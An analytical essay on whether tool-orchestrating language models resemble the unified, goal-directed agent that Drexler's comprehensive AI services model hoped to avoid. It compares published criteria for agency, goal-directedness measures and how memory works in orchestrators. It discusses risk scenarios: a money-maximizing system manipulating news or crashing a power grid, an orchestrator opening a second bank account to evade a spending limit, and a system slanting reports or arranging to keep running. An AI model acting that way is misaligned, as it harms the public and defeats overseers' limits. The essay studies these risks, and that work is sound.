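# Is a language model that orchestrates tools the unified agent that comprehensive AI services were meant to avoid?

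## What was the unified agent that comprehensive AI services were meant to avoid?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could become general without any single system becoming a general, self-directed agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a growing collection of task-focused systems could come to perform any task people want done, at or above the level of human experts. Earlier writers on AI risk had worried about a single artificial mind with goals of its own. In Drexler's view, people might still build such a mind, but they wouldn't need it to get the benefits of advanced AI.

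Many products that AI companies now sell don't fit neatly into either side of this contrast. Suppose a user asks a language model for a study of the market for electric cargo bikes in Germany and France. The model writes a plan, searches the web, writes a short program to clean up the sales figures, starts a helper model for each country, and combines their results into a report with a recommendation. The user typed one sentence, and the model did the rest, including choosing what to look up and what to hand over to a helper. This could be seen as a service, like a translation program with a broader task, or as an early and still limited form of the agent.

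### How a language model comes to run a piece of work

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. The program repeatedly predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Much factual knowledge ends up in the weights. The tutorial *parametric memory and context*, from Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict.

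The prompt is the text a user supplies. The model's answer depends on the prompt and on whatever else is in its context window. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines the window as all the text the model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. In the market study, the sales figures that the model fetched a minute ago are in the window, while the general knowledge that Germany has more inhabitants than France is in the weights.

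A language model on its own only produces text, and a tool call turns some of that text into action. The developer lists the available tools in the prompt (a search engine, a place to run code, perhaps an email account) and gives the format for requesting them. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software outside the model runs the search or the program and adds the result to the context window. The model continues from the longer text and may write another request. A task like the market study takes many such rounds. An orchestrator is a language model that uses this loop to break a request into steps, choose tools or other models for each step, and combine the results. Engineers often call the helper models "subagents", but a model can have that name without being an agent in any sense that matters here.

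Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a score, or reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Drexler stresses that the finished system then performs without receiving any reward, so it is a mistake to assume that every system trained this way seeks reward.

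People use "the model" to mean at least three things. It can mean the trained weights, which are the same for every user, or one run, from the request to the finished report. It can also mean the whole deployment, which is the installed system with its stored files, permissions, schedule and standing instructions. A claim can be true of one and false of another. For example, the weights may stay fixed for months while the deployment's files change every hour.

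### General capability from limited tasks

In his 2018 London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, which has the same title as his later report, Drexler started from the question of where AI systems come from. He observed that the people who first thought about advanced AI had no such systems to look at. They abstracted from the intelligent actors they did know, human beings, and arrived at a rational agent that picks its actions to bring about the outcomes it values most. By 2018 there was better evidence from actual AI systems, which came out of research and development and performed tasks.

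Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. A service typically delivers a particular result within a budget and by a certain time. His standard example is machine translation, where the system takes a sentence, returns it in another language, and is then finished. Translating a chemistry textbook well may require a good deal of chemistry, but the task includes no goal beyond producing the translation.

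An obvious objection is that a heap of translators, theorem provers and route planners does not amount to general intelligence, because there will always be some task for which nobody has built a system. Drexler replies that building a system for a new task is itself a task. The argument takes three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate human tasks of every kind, bit by bit. (This is an assumption, and Drexler says so.)
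2. AI research and development consists of human tasks, such as designing networks, testing them and fixing what users complain about.
3. So AI will automate that work as well, and the automated version can supply new services on demand.

If this is right, the collection is general even though no member of it can do everything. In the talk, Drexler said that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", plays the same role as the G in AGI, or artificial general intelligence. He avoided "AGI" because people who use the term usually mean an agent. His services include one that coordinates the others behind a single interface, which sounds much like an orchestrator.

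Drexler applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers pictured one system rewriting itself at increasing speed. Drexler thinks the explosion is possible without such a system. Better tools help people and programs develop still better tools, as already happens in engineering, and the improvement is spread across the technology as a whole.

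Drexler prefers separate services to a unified agent mainly because they give people more places to intervene. Developers can test a component by itself, control what information reaches it, and use a competing system to criticise its output. He therefore offers the services model both as a description of how AI development works and as advice to keep it that way. If companies have started to build unified agents, the description is wrong to that extent, but the advice may be as good as before.

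### The agent on the other side of the argument

Drexler was arguing against what he calls an "AGI agent", sometimes a "unitary" one. He gives no one-line definition, but describes it most clearly in a list of assumptions that he found to be common, though far from universal, in writing about advanced AI. He thought these assumptions were tacitly based on biology. Animals need the assumed features to live, but engineers can include them or leave them out.

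| What people assumed of advanced AI | What Drexler set against it |
|---|---|
| It exists as an individual | Coordinated components make up the system |
| It learns from its own experience | Developers train it on pooled data |
| It develops by modifying itself | Developers build it and later update it |
| It exists continuously | It starts up on demand |
| It pursues goals in the world | It performs specific tasks |

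Much of the argument behind the table is based on self-driving cars. A car with a conversational interface looks like an individual, but it contains separate parts for vision, planning and speech, which engineers can test and reuse elsewhere. The car also doesn't need to learn as an individual. A maker that pools experience from N cars collects a given amount in roughly 1/N of the time one car would take, so a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. The maker can then train a new version centrally, test it and send it to the whole fleet.

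This arrangement also removes the need for self-modification, because the maker does the improving and each released version can stay unchanged while in use. This relies on a distinction between learning and competence, which people tend to conflate because humans have both. Drexler asks the reader to imagine an expert who takes a drug and can no longer form long-term memories. The expert could still solve hard problems, and we would still call that person intelligent.

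Unlike an animal, a translation program doesn't have to exist continuously. It can run for one sentence, then stop and keep nothing.

Most of the danger comes from the property in the last row of the table. A system whose task is to write a market study is finished once the user has a good enough study. If its goal is instead to make one manufacturer the leading seller of cargo bikes, it isn't finished at that point and may never be. The study is then only one of many ways to pursue the goal, and the system could slant it, or arrange to still be running next year, because both would help. Much of the concern among writers on AI risk came from goals of this second kind, because money, access and continued operation help achieve almost any of them.

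The unified agent also differs from the services model in where its new abilities come from. In the services model, systems distinct from the product develop new capabilities in the open. In the classic picture, as Drexler describes it, a single opaque agent develops itself, so outsiders would see it become more capable without seeing how. Drexler objected to this on engineering as well as safety grounds. The agent would have to contain the equivalent of all of AI research, and putting that research inside one system makes self-improvement sound simple but does not make it simpler.

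The unified agent is a single, continuing, general system that learns from its own history, extends its own abilities out of sight, and pursues open-ended goals in the world. This is a reconstruction, and it works better as a description than as a test, because Drexler does not say how many of these features a system must have or which count most. Some are harmless alone. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps the flat is an individual and learns from its own experience, but it poses little danger. A group of trading programs could lack both features, sharing centrally trained weights and restarting every morning, and still do great damage if their owner had set them to make as much money as possible by any means.

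### What Drexler did not reject

The services model includes agents. Drexler counts them among the products that AI development can supply, and he expects people to want systems that plan and act in the world. When a listener in London asked at what point a service becomes an agent, Drexler answered that many services are agents already, and that nobody has a sharp definition. His own rough definition, which covers autonomous cars, was a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning, and interacts with the world.

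The model that wrote the market study also meets this everyday standard, so the answer to the opening question is "both". That answer is of little use, because the standard puts a delivery robot in the same class as the artificial mind that might escape human control. Drexler distinguished them by the kind of goal they have, and in particular by whether the work ends.

Drexler went further in the same discussion, describing a service that gets to know a person, learns what they want, and carries out plans in the world on their behalf, within the law and after checking a prediction of what other people would object to. He expected the system to offer options before taking any action with large effects. He thought of this system as a service, though it is not far from an orchestrator with a long memory and permission to spend money.

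General knowledge is allowed too. Drexler devotes a section of the report to arguing that very broad knowledge is compatible with a tightly limited task, and translation is again his example. Readers have sometimes understood the model more narrowly. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that services merely map inputs to outputs within a specific domain, and that nobody could ask the service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket. That description alone would exclude a system that writes code, reads French sales reports and delegates work, but Alexander later notes that Drexler would still count a system with knowledge across many domains as a service. His view of automating AI research is harder to reconcile with the report. Alexander supposes that automating every part of it would be an eccentric project and nobody's first choice,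 whereas for Drexler this automation drives the whole process.

The narrow reading has some support. Drexler expected AI systems to specialise. He thought that cost would eliminate abilities a task did not require, so an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle, and he found it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. General-purpose language models count against that expectation because they translate, program and plan with the same weights, but they do not show that the unified agent he described exists. He also argued that a system can have human-like competence across many tasks without acquiring human-like goals, and the agent's breadth of skill worried him less than its other features.

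Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and suggested regarding AGI as a possible branch off the path that leads to comprehensive services. He thought people would probably take that branch unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want AGI built. He used the same phrase about agents and non-agents in general, and warned that services nobody designed as an agent might start to behave like one after somebody connects them. An orchestrator with a search engine, a code runner and several helper models is a set of connected services, so the warning applies to it.

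Drexler singles out one case as particularly difficult, in which people may deliberately build highly adaptive agents that pursue open-ended goals in the world, such as maximizing money. Elsewhere in the report he describes how this could happen. Someone gives a system driven by reinforcement learning the ability to read from and write to the internet, including access to other AI services, and the objective of maximizing the net flow of money into certain accounts. The system could then make more money from a bet that a share price will fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. This scenario requires only an open-ended objective, wide access and enough skill, without a lasting individual or a secret programme of self-improvement.

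This case shows why inspecting an orchestrator's weights isn't enough to classify it. The same model, tools and helpers could take on "Write me a study of the cargo-bike market", which ends with a document, or "Run my cargo-bike business and make as much money as you can", which has no end point. Somewhere between the two requests, the service may become something close to the agent that Drexler hoped the world could do without. How close depends on its memory (what it carries from one run to the next, and whether that changes its own later behaviour), goals (whether it has any beyond the request), planning horizon (how far ahead the outcomes that affect its choices lie), resources (whether it gathers more money or access than the work needs) and unity (whether the orchestrator and its helpers amount to one agent or to several systems doing a job together).

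## Which properties would make an orchestrating model a goal-directed general agent?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea of a rational agent its standard form in the 1940s. They proved that if a decision-maker's choices between uncertain prospects meet a few reasonable conditions, those choices maximize the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. One condition forbids preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. One might therefore count an orchestrator as a goal-directed agent if its choices are consistent.

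Drexler pointed out that this test is easy to pass. A system fails only if no utility function could account for its choices. A system that never acts has made no choices to account for. A system that values all outcomes equally can do anything and still pass, because every option is as good as the next. A system that acts only once can't contradict itself. If we count a whole market study as one action, an orchestrator that writes the study and stops passes automatically, since the utility function could assign 1 to that study and 0 to everything else.

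Failing the test shows just as little about whether a system is goal-directed. People often contradict themselves and still pursue careers for decades. An orchestrator whose recommendation depended on the order in which the user listed the options would fail the test, but it might still be very good at accumulating money in an account.

### What the published criteria have in common

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites a richer description, a list of six properties that the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew up in 2020. They are self-awareness (the system represents itself as part of the world), planning (it considers many courses of action), consequentialism (it chooses between them by their outcomes), scale (it takes into account effects that are far away or far in the future), coherence (all its parts work towards one plan) and flexibility (it changes the plan when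 circumstances change). Each property comes in degrees.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out to identify systems that could have a reason to seek power over people. He requires advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. A language model that only writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify. The orchestrator in the market study comes closer because it carries out the plan it writes.

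Carlsmith deliberately left several features out of the definition of an agentic planner, partly in response to Drexler. An agentic planner's objectives don't have to be long-term or constant, and it doesn't have to modify itself or learn while in use. It can plan only when somebody gives it a task and have no objectives between tasks. By this standard, a good enough service of the kind Drexler describes would count as an agentic planner.

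Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition altogether. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal although nobody has specified how.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
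- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions over a long period.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. The market study is similar. "Long-term planning" is broader than it sounds. Forty linked tool calls in twenty minutes would meet the first half of the definition even if none of them involved planning beyond that afternoon.

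*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the most detailed scheme. It compares seven earlier definitions and proposes four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. The other two dimensions are the complexity of the system's goals and the generality of its skills. The paper rates Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, with tools attached, at level 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality and level 4 for goal complexity. It rates a Waymo self-driving car at level 2 for generality and level 4 for the other three.

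These scores are useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system, but a high score doesn't indicate the kind of agent Drexler warned about. The self-driving car, one of his main examples of the services approach, ranks above the language model on autonomy and efficacy. Goal complexity is also a poor measure of the danger. Translating a country's legal code into Finnish is a complicated job, but it has a clear end. "Make as much money as you can" has no end, yet it would count as the simpler goal if complexity were measured by the length of a goal's shortest description, an option Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention. Only their top level, at which a system generates its own goals without bound, comes close to what Drexler had in mind.

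| Property | Ngo | Carlsmith | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts towards a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plans or links several steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at higher levels |
| Works out the method itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at higher levels |
| Takes the distant future into account | Yes | Not required | Yes, or linked decisions | Not required |
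| Can represent its own position in the world | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Has broad skills | Not listed | Only skills that bring power | Not listed | Yes |
| Acts as one | Yes | Not required | Not listed | Not listed |

The lists agree on the first three rows. An orchestrator meets all three when it writes a market study, as would many of Drexler's services. These properties therefore matter least to his distinction, while time and unity, on which the lists differ, matter a good deal to it.

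Many writers also use the word "autonomy", which is among the attributes that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects from 21 scholarly works. It is a poor criterion because people define it differently. Chan and colleagues quote one definition of autonomy as the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. They also quote the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines a system as autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own observations and learning instead of its designer's knowledge. A welding robot that works alone all night is highly autonomous by the first definition but hardly autonomous by the second.

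### Three tests for whether a system has a goal

All four lists require a goal, so to apply them we have to decide when a system has one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. The practical way to guess a strong chess program's next move is to assume that it is trying to win and look for a good move. But if we already know that a thermostat's switch closes below 20 degrees, saying that it "wants" the room to be at 20 doesn't help us predict what it will do.

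Dennett's test is weak because its answer depends on what else the observer knows. It also doesn't settle how far the goal extends. The assumption that an orchestrator is trying to finish the study may predict its next ten tool calls very well, but so might the assumption that it is trying to finish the study so that the company keeps using it.

Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test for agency, which defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different one if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

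They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the chosen way with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and lets the mouse find out. By this test, the mouse is an agent if it switches to choosing left, and more like the rock if it always chooses right whatever the odds.

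By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, since its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy (the rule the system follows to choose its actions) in a different environment, but the finished policy usually stays fixed.

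An orchestrator's weights are frozen too, but the analogy may not hold, because the orchestrator can read about many changes during a run. If its context window contains a warning that saving to a certain folder now deletes the file, a competent orchestrator will save somewhere else. A tester could use this to find out which outcomes affect its choices. If the orchestrator's behaviour changes when an action's effect on the study changes, but not when the action's effect on the orchestrator's own future operation changes, that would be some evidence that its goal is limited to the study. The tester would need to check that the orchestrator had taken in both changes.

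A third approach turns Dennett's idea into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{p\in P_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log p(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

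Here π is the system's actual policy and U is the utility function under test. D runs over the system's decisions, Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. P_U is a set of model policies that pursue U with every possible degree of success, each as random as that degree allows. It includes the less successful policies because an agent can pursue a goal badly. The formula uses the model policy that best predicts the system's actual choices, and measures how much better it predicts them than a uniform guess does.

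Take a simpler mouse that can see the cheese and has two options, towards it or away from it. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation, in natural logarithms, goes as follows:

1. In a single decision, each model policy chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β stands for how strongly the policy pursues the cheese.
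2. The best fit is β = log 2. The two options then have weights 2 and ½, so the model goes towards the cheese with probability 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, exactly as the mouse does.
3. The average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
4. A uniform guess gives each option probability ½, which has a log-probability of −0.69.
5. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0 for every utility function, although it passes the consistency test as an agent indifferent between all outcomes. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. A mouse that avoids the cheese four times out of five scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it four times out of five, because the measure counts reliable failure as much as reliable success.

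MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown utility functions by searching through a set of candidates. The tester has to restrict this set, because a utility function that rewarded exactly what the system did would always fit. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and options, so scores on long and short tasks aren't directly comparable.

All three tests show a kind of goal-directedness that Drexler did not object to. A good service should score highly for completing its task. Its score for pursuing outcomes beyond the task, such as the balance of an account next year, would distinguish it from the agent he feared.

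### Five properties that bear on Drexler's risk

Cross-task memory, persistent goals, a long planning horizon, open-ended resource acquisition and unity help distinguish a goal-directed agent from one of Drexler's services. Breadth of skill, freedom from supervision and direct access to the world affect how much damage a system could do, but they don't distinguish the two because Drexler's services can have them too.

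None of the four lists includes cross-task memory, which lets one run change what the system does in a later one. The closest is a 1997 definition, one of seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare, under which an autonomous agent acts over time, on its own agenda, to affect what it senses in the future. Drexler treats the absence of memory as a safeguard. When people apply a fixed copy of a system to one problem after another, it makes each decision without information about the others, which leaves little opportunity for coordinated deception. A memory store weakens that safeguard, although a store that holds only contact details, for example, is harmless enough.

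A goal is persistent if the system still has it after completing a user's task. Drexler's translation program has no goal that extends beyond the sentence it is translating. If an orchestrator had a goal that outlasted its tasks, it could use every task to advance that goal, and the user could no longer assume that it had chosen each step to complete the task. The blog post *Agenty AGI* (2022) similarly interprets Drexler as saying that software becomes more of an agent as its goals cover more domains and longer periods.

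A long planning horizon makes instrumental subgoals worth pursuing. In a bounded task, later or external effects don't contribute to success, so Drexler expects that developers who optimize a system for such a task, and count its resource use against it, will eliminate planning for those effects. Extra money or continued operation becomes useful to the system only when later outcomes count. The planning horizon can be short even when the task takes a long time. An orchestrator might spend a week on a mathematical proof without considering any effects beyond completing it.

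Resource acquisition is open-ended when a system gathers money, access or computing power beyond what the task needs, and no amount is enough. Unlike the other four properties, this is a kind of behaviour. It could be a symptom of far-reaching goals, and it is also how a system with such goals would become hard to stop. But a system's resources can also grow when it has no such goals. Drexler observes that AI systems typically acquire resources by providing services that people pay for. He calls such tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's bending towards light, and warns against mistaking them for a will. For example, if a translation service becomes popular and its owner rents more computers to run it, the service gains resources without having planned to.

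Unity is what Ngo called coherence. Drexler's safeguards depend heavily on systems not being unified. If a system and the competitor that criticizes its output shared a hidden goal, the criticism would be worthless. Separate systems also let the client choose which one to talk to. Drexler adds that even a set of perfectly rational agents need not behave like one agent, because there is no standard way to combine their utilities and they may work against each other. Under Carlsmith's criteria, however, many parts could together make up a planner even if none of them plans on its own.

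None of the five properties is enough on its own to make an orchestrating model a goal-directed general agent, and the order in which a system acquires them makes little difference. Persistent goals and a long horizon matter most, because they give a system a reason to use the other properties. Memory and unity make it easier for the system to complete a plan.

### Where a property sits and where it came from

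Two more questions apply to each of the five properties: whether it belongs to the model, the run or the deployment, and whether a person assigned it or it arose without anyone asking for it. Neither Drexler nor the other authors ask these questions together.

Where a goal is located determines what would have to change to remove it. If an orchestrator has a persistent goal because the deployment's standing instructions contain one, the owner can delete that line. A goal that training had put into the weights would appear in every deployment of the model, even those whose instructions never mention it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly stress that tools, memory and the manner of deployment can greatly change an agent's profile while the base model stays the same. Kenton and colleagues would add the training process as a fourth place to look, since they think that simple agents get much of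 their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

A goal that someone assigned is easier to find than one that arises unasked, because there is an instruction to read and a person accountable for it. It isn't necessarily safe, since a person also assigned the goal in Drexler's money-maximizing case. A goal that arises unasked is worrying even at a small scale, because nobody chose it or set limits on it.

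Some cases fall in between. Suppose a user tells an orchestrator to run a shop, and it opens a second bank account to get around a spending limit. The orchestrator chose this means itself, without being asked to open an account. Whether opening it counts as seeking resources beyond the task depends on what the instruction reasonably allowed, and people could disagree about that.

### A thermostat, a chess engine, a company and an orchestrator

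The orchestrator appears twice in this comparison, since the same weights can take on a bounded task or an open-ended one.

| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Company | Orchestrator writing a study | Orchestrator told to maximize a business's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task memory | No | Usually none between games | Yes | Only with a memory store | Yes, if it has a memory store |
| Persistent goal | Its setting | No, the game ends | Yes | Not assigned | Assigned |
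| Planning horizon | None | End of the game | Often years | The finished study | No stated limit |
| Open-ended resources | No | No | Often | Not assigned | Assigned |
| Unity | One device | One program | Partial | Unclear | Unclear |

A thermostat has a persistent goal in a very minimal sense, since its setting stays in force long after the person who chose it has left. This isn't a concern, because the thermostat reacts only to the current temperature and can't plan.

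Chess engines show more clearly that a system can be goal-directed without being dangerous. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, as an agentic planner. We can predict its behavior very well by assuming it is trying to win, and a strong engine should score highly on MEG for the goal of winning. But it plans no further than the end of the game, and the only resources it gathers are pieces on the board. Carlsmith says that AlphaGo, a related program, lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

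A company has all five properties to some degree, and it can acquire them gradually. *Agenty AGI* illustrates this with an imaginary pizza business. At first the owner makes every decision and the cooks follow his recipes exactly. He can keep control of policy up to a few hundred employees, by which time supervision takes up most of his attention. With thousands, he has to delegate, so he gives the staff a general idea of how to balance taste against health. The business is then at least weakly an agent, although he still limits how much it may spend on long-term development. If he later moves his money into many companies and rewards whichever promise the highest future profits, he no longer tries very hard to control how much they spend on long-term development. He gives up control in stages because supervision takes too much of his attention, and nobody decides to create an agent with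 open-ended goals.

Companies also show that assigned goals can cause trouble. People set a company's aims, other people carry them out and can object, and the law restrains it, but companies still do harm that their owners never asked for. Drexler thought that corporations that ran themselves and maximized profit without constraints could create enormous risks.

The two orchestrators differ in the persistent goal, unlimited horizon and pursuit of money that the owner of the business assigned to one of them. All three come from the deployment, and both orchestrators have the same weights. The model itself may also have some of these properties without being assigned them, which is harder to check. In that case, they could also be present while it writes the study.

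## How does an orchestrating model work, and what does it carry from one task to the next?

Cross-task memory is the easiest of the five properties to look for, because most of what an orchestrator carries from one task to the next is text that a person can read. To find that text, we have to follow a task from the request to the last step.

Engineers call the software that runs the model's tools the harness. It starts a run by putting the user's request, the developer's instructions and the list of tools into the context window. Then the loop of tool calls begins. If a search for French sales figures finds nothing, the failed search is in the window, and the model may try a trade association instead.

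During the run, the context window is the model's only direct record of what it has done. After the sixth step, we could copy the window's text to another computer and have the same model continue there with the seventh. Developers use this to recover from crashes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes regular checkpoints from which a run can resume. The copy might take a different seventh step, though. Anthropic found that even with identical prompts, agents took different routes to an answer.

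The loop usually ends when the model writes an answer instead of another tool request. The harness can also end it by enforcing a limit on steps, time or money. The model can be wrong about whether the work is finished, but the harness's limit holds whatever the model writes. Early versions of Anthropic's system searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or carried on when they already had enough, so its engineers added rules about effort to the prompt. Finding a simple fact should take one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, and a direct comparison should take two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each. Unlike the harness's limits, these rules are only text in the context window, so the model can still break them.

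### Delegation to subagents

Anthropic describes the research feature of its Claude products. A lead agent, an orchestrator in the sense used here, reads the question and makes a plan. It saves the plan outside its context window, because the harness cuts off text once the window exceeds 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then starts several subagents, each with its own empty context window.

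A subagent's only information about the job is the lead agent's task description, which gives an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The subagent runs its own loop of searches and returns its findings. The lead agent reads them and either starts more subagents or stops. Finally, another model instance matches the claims in the report to their sources, and the user gets the result.

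Information gets lost in both directions between a lead agent and its subagents. A subagent might read 100,000 tokens of web pages and return a 1,000-token summary, and the lead agent never sees the rest. Anthropic therefore recommends that subagents save long results, such as code or data, to files and return only a reference. Information was also lost when the lead agent gave vague instructions. When it wrote little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Subagents in the 2025 system couldn't coordinate with each other, and the lead agent couldn't steer them while it waited for them to finish.

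With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system still did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the lead agent divided the work among subagents and succeeded.

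This figure comes from a company's private test of its own product, with models that are more than a year old. It also doesn't separate the benefit of delegation from the benefit of using more tokens. Agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and systems with several agents used about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. So the subagents seem to help mainly by reading more text than one context window can hold. Anthropic thought the design was a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context, such as most coding.

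### A market study in ten steps

Suppose the user who wants the cargo-bike study also asks the orchestrator to email it to a colleague and put a date for an update in the calendar. The weights stay the same throughout, so the table leaves them out.

| Step | Context window | Files | Outside accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user sends the request | Request, instructions, list of tools | Any notes from earlier runs | Nothing new |
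| 2. The orchestrator writes a plan | Adds the plan | Adds a copy of the plan | Nothing new |
| 3. It searches for sales figures | Adds search results | No change | Nothing new |
| 4. It starts a helper for each country | Adds two task descriptions | No change | Nothing new |
| 5. The helpers finish | Adds two short summaries | Adds two tables of figures | Nothing new |
| 6. It cleans up the figures | Adds a program and its output | Adds the program and a clean table | Nothing new |
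| 7. It looks for a missing French figure | Adds more search results | Adds the figure to the table | Nothing new |
| 8. The window fills up | A summary replaces the older text | No change | Nothing new |
| 9. It writes the study | Adds the study | Adds the study | Nothing new |
| 10. It sends the study and saves a note | Adds confirmations | Adds a note that the user wants prices in euros | An email and a calendar entry |
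| After the run | Empty | Plan, tables, program, study, note | An email and a calendar entry |

The harness discards the window at the end, including the dead ends, the rejected sources and most of the reasons for the recommendation. The helpers' windows had already disappeared at step 5. The company that runs the system may keep a log, but the model doesn't have access to it unless somebody provides it. The files survive only if the harness keeps the folder, and some harnesses delete it after every run. The email is already in the colleague's inbox, so deleting the orchestrator's files won't affect it.

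A month later, the user asks for the same study of Italy. The new run can use the note about euros and the clean table only if the harness puts them into the new context window or gives the model a tool for finding them. A saved file counts as memory here only if a later run opens it, because otherwise it doesn't change what the system does.

### How information survives a run

The summary at step 8 is the most limited kind of memory. It lets a run continue after its window fills, but it loses detail, and if the window fills again, the second summary will be partly a summary of the first. By itself, the summary doesn't outlast the run. In very long conversations, Anthropic has agents summarise each finished phase and save the essentials outside the window. The agents can then start a subagent with an empty window and a handover note. It is then hard to say whether one run is continuing or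 a second has begun, since a new run with a memory store also starts from an empty window and some notes.

Notes and files are the simplest way to carry information from one task to the next. When there are too many to fit in the context window, the system has to select the relevant ones. One common method converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The harness then fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the current request. Alternatively, the model can search the files itself, as a programmer would.

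Both ideas became well known in 2023. MemGPT borrowed its design from computer operating systems. It treats the context window as fast memory and an outside store as a disk, and the model issues commands to move text between them. In Generative Agents, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 characters in a simulated town, all controlled by a language model whose weights stayed fixed. The software recorded what each character observed and retrieved the records that scored highest for recency, importance and relevance. From time to time, the model drew general conclusions from the records and stored those too. When the researchers gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party, the invitation spread over the following simulated days and several guests came.

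Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude now have memory features that work on the same principle. The provider's software saves facts from a user's conversations and adds some of them to later prompts. The user doesn't have to manage any files, but can view and delete the saved facts.

What an agent learns in one task can affect later tasks without being stored as a memory. Anthropic built an agent that tries out a badly described tool dozens of times and then rewrites the description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, although they had no record of the trials.

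The last way is retraining. A developer can use logs of past runs to train a new version of the model, and the experience then ends up in the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, covers all these cases with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system keeps outside them, and e for the new experience, such as a record of tool calls or a user's complaint. U is the procedure that turns experience into lasting changes, and n counts the updates. In an orchestrator with a memory store, U changes s but not θ. Retraining changes θ. Without a memory store or retraining, θ and s stay the same, so the system starts its thousandth market study from the same state as its first.

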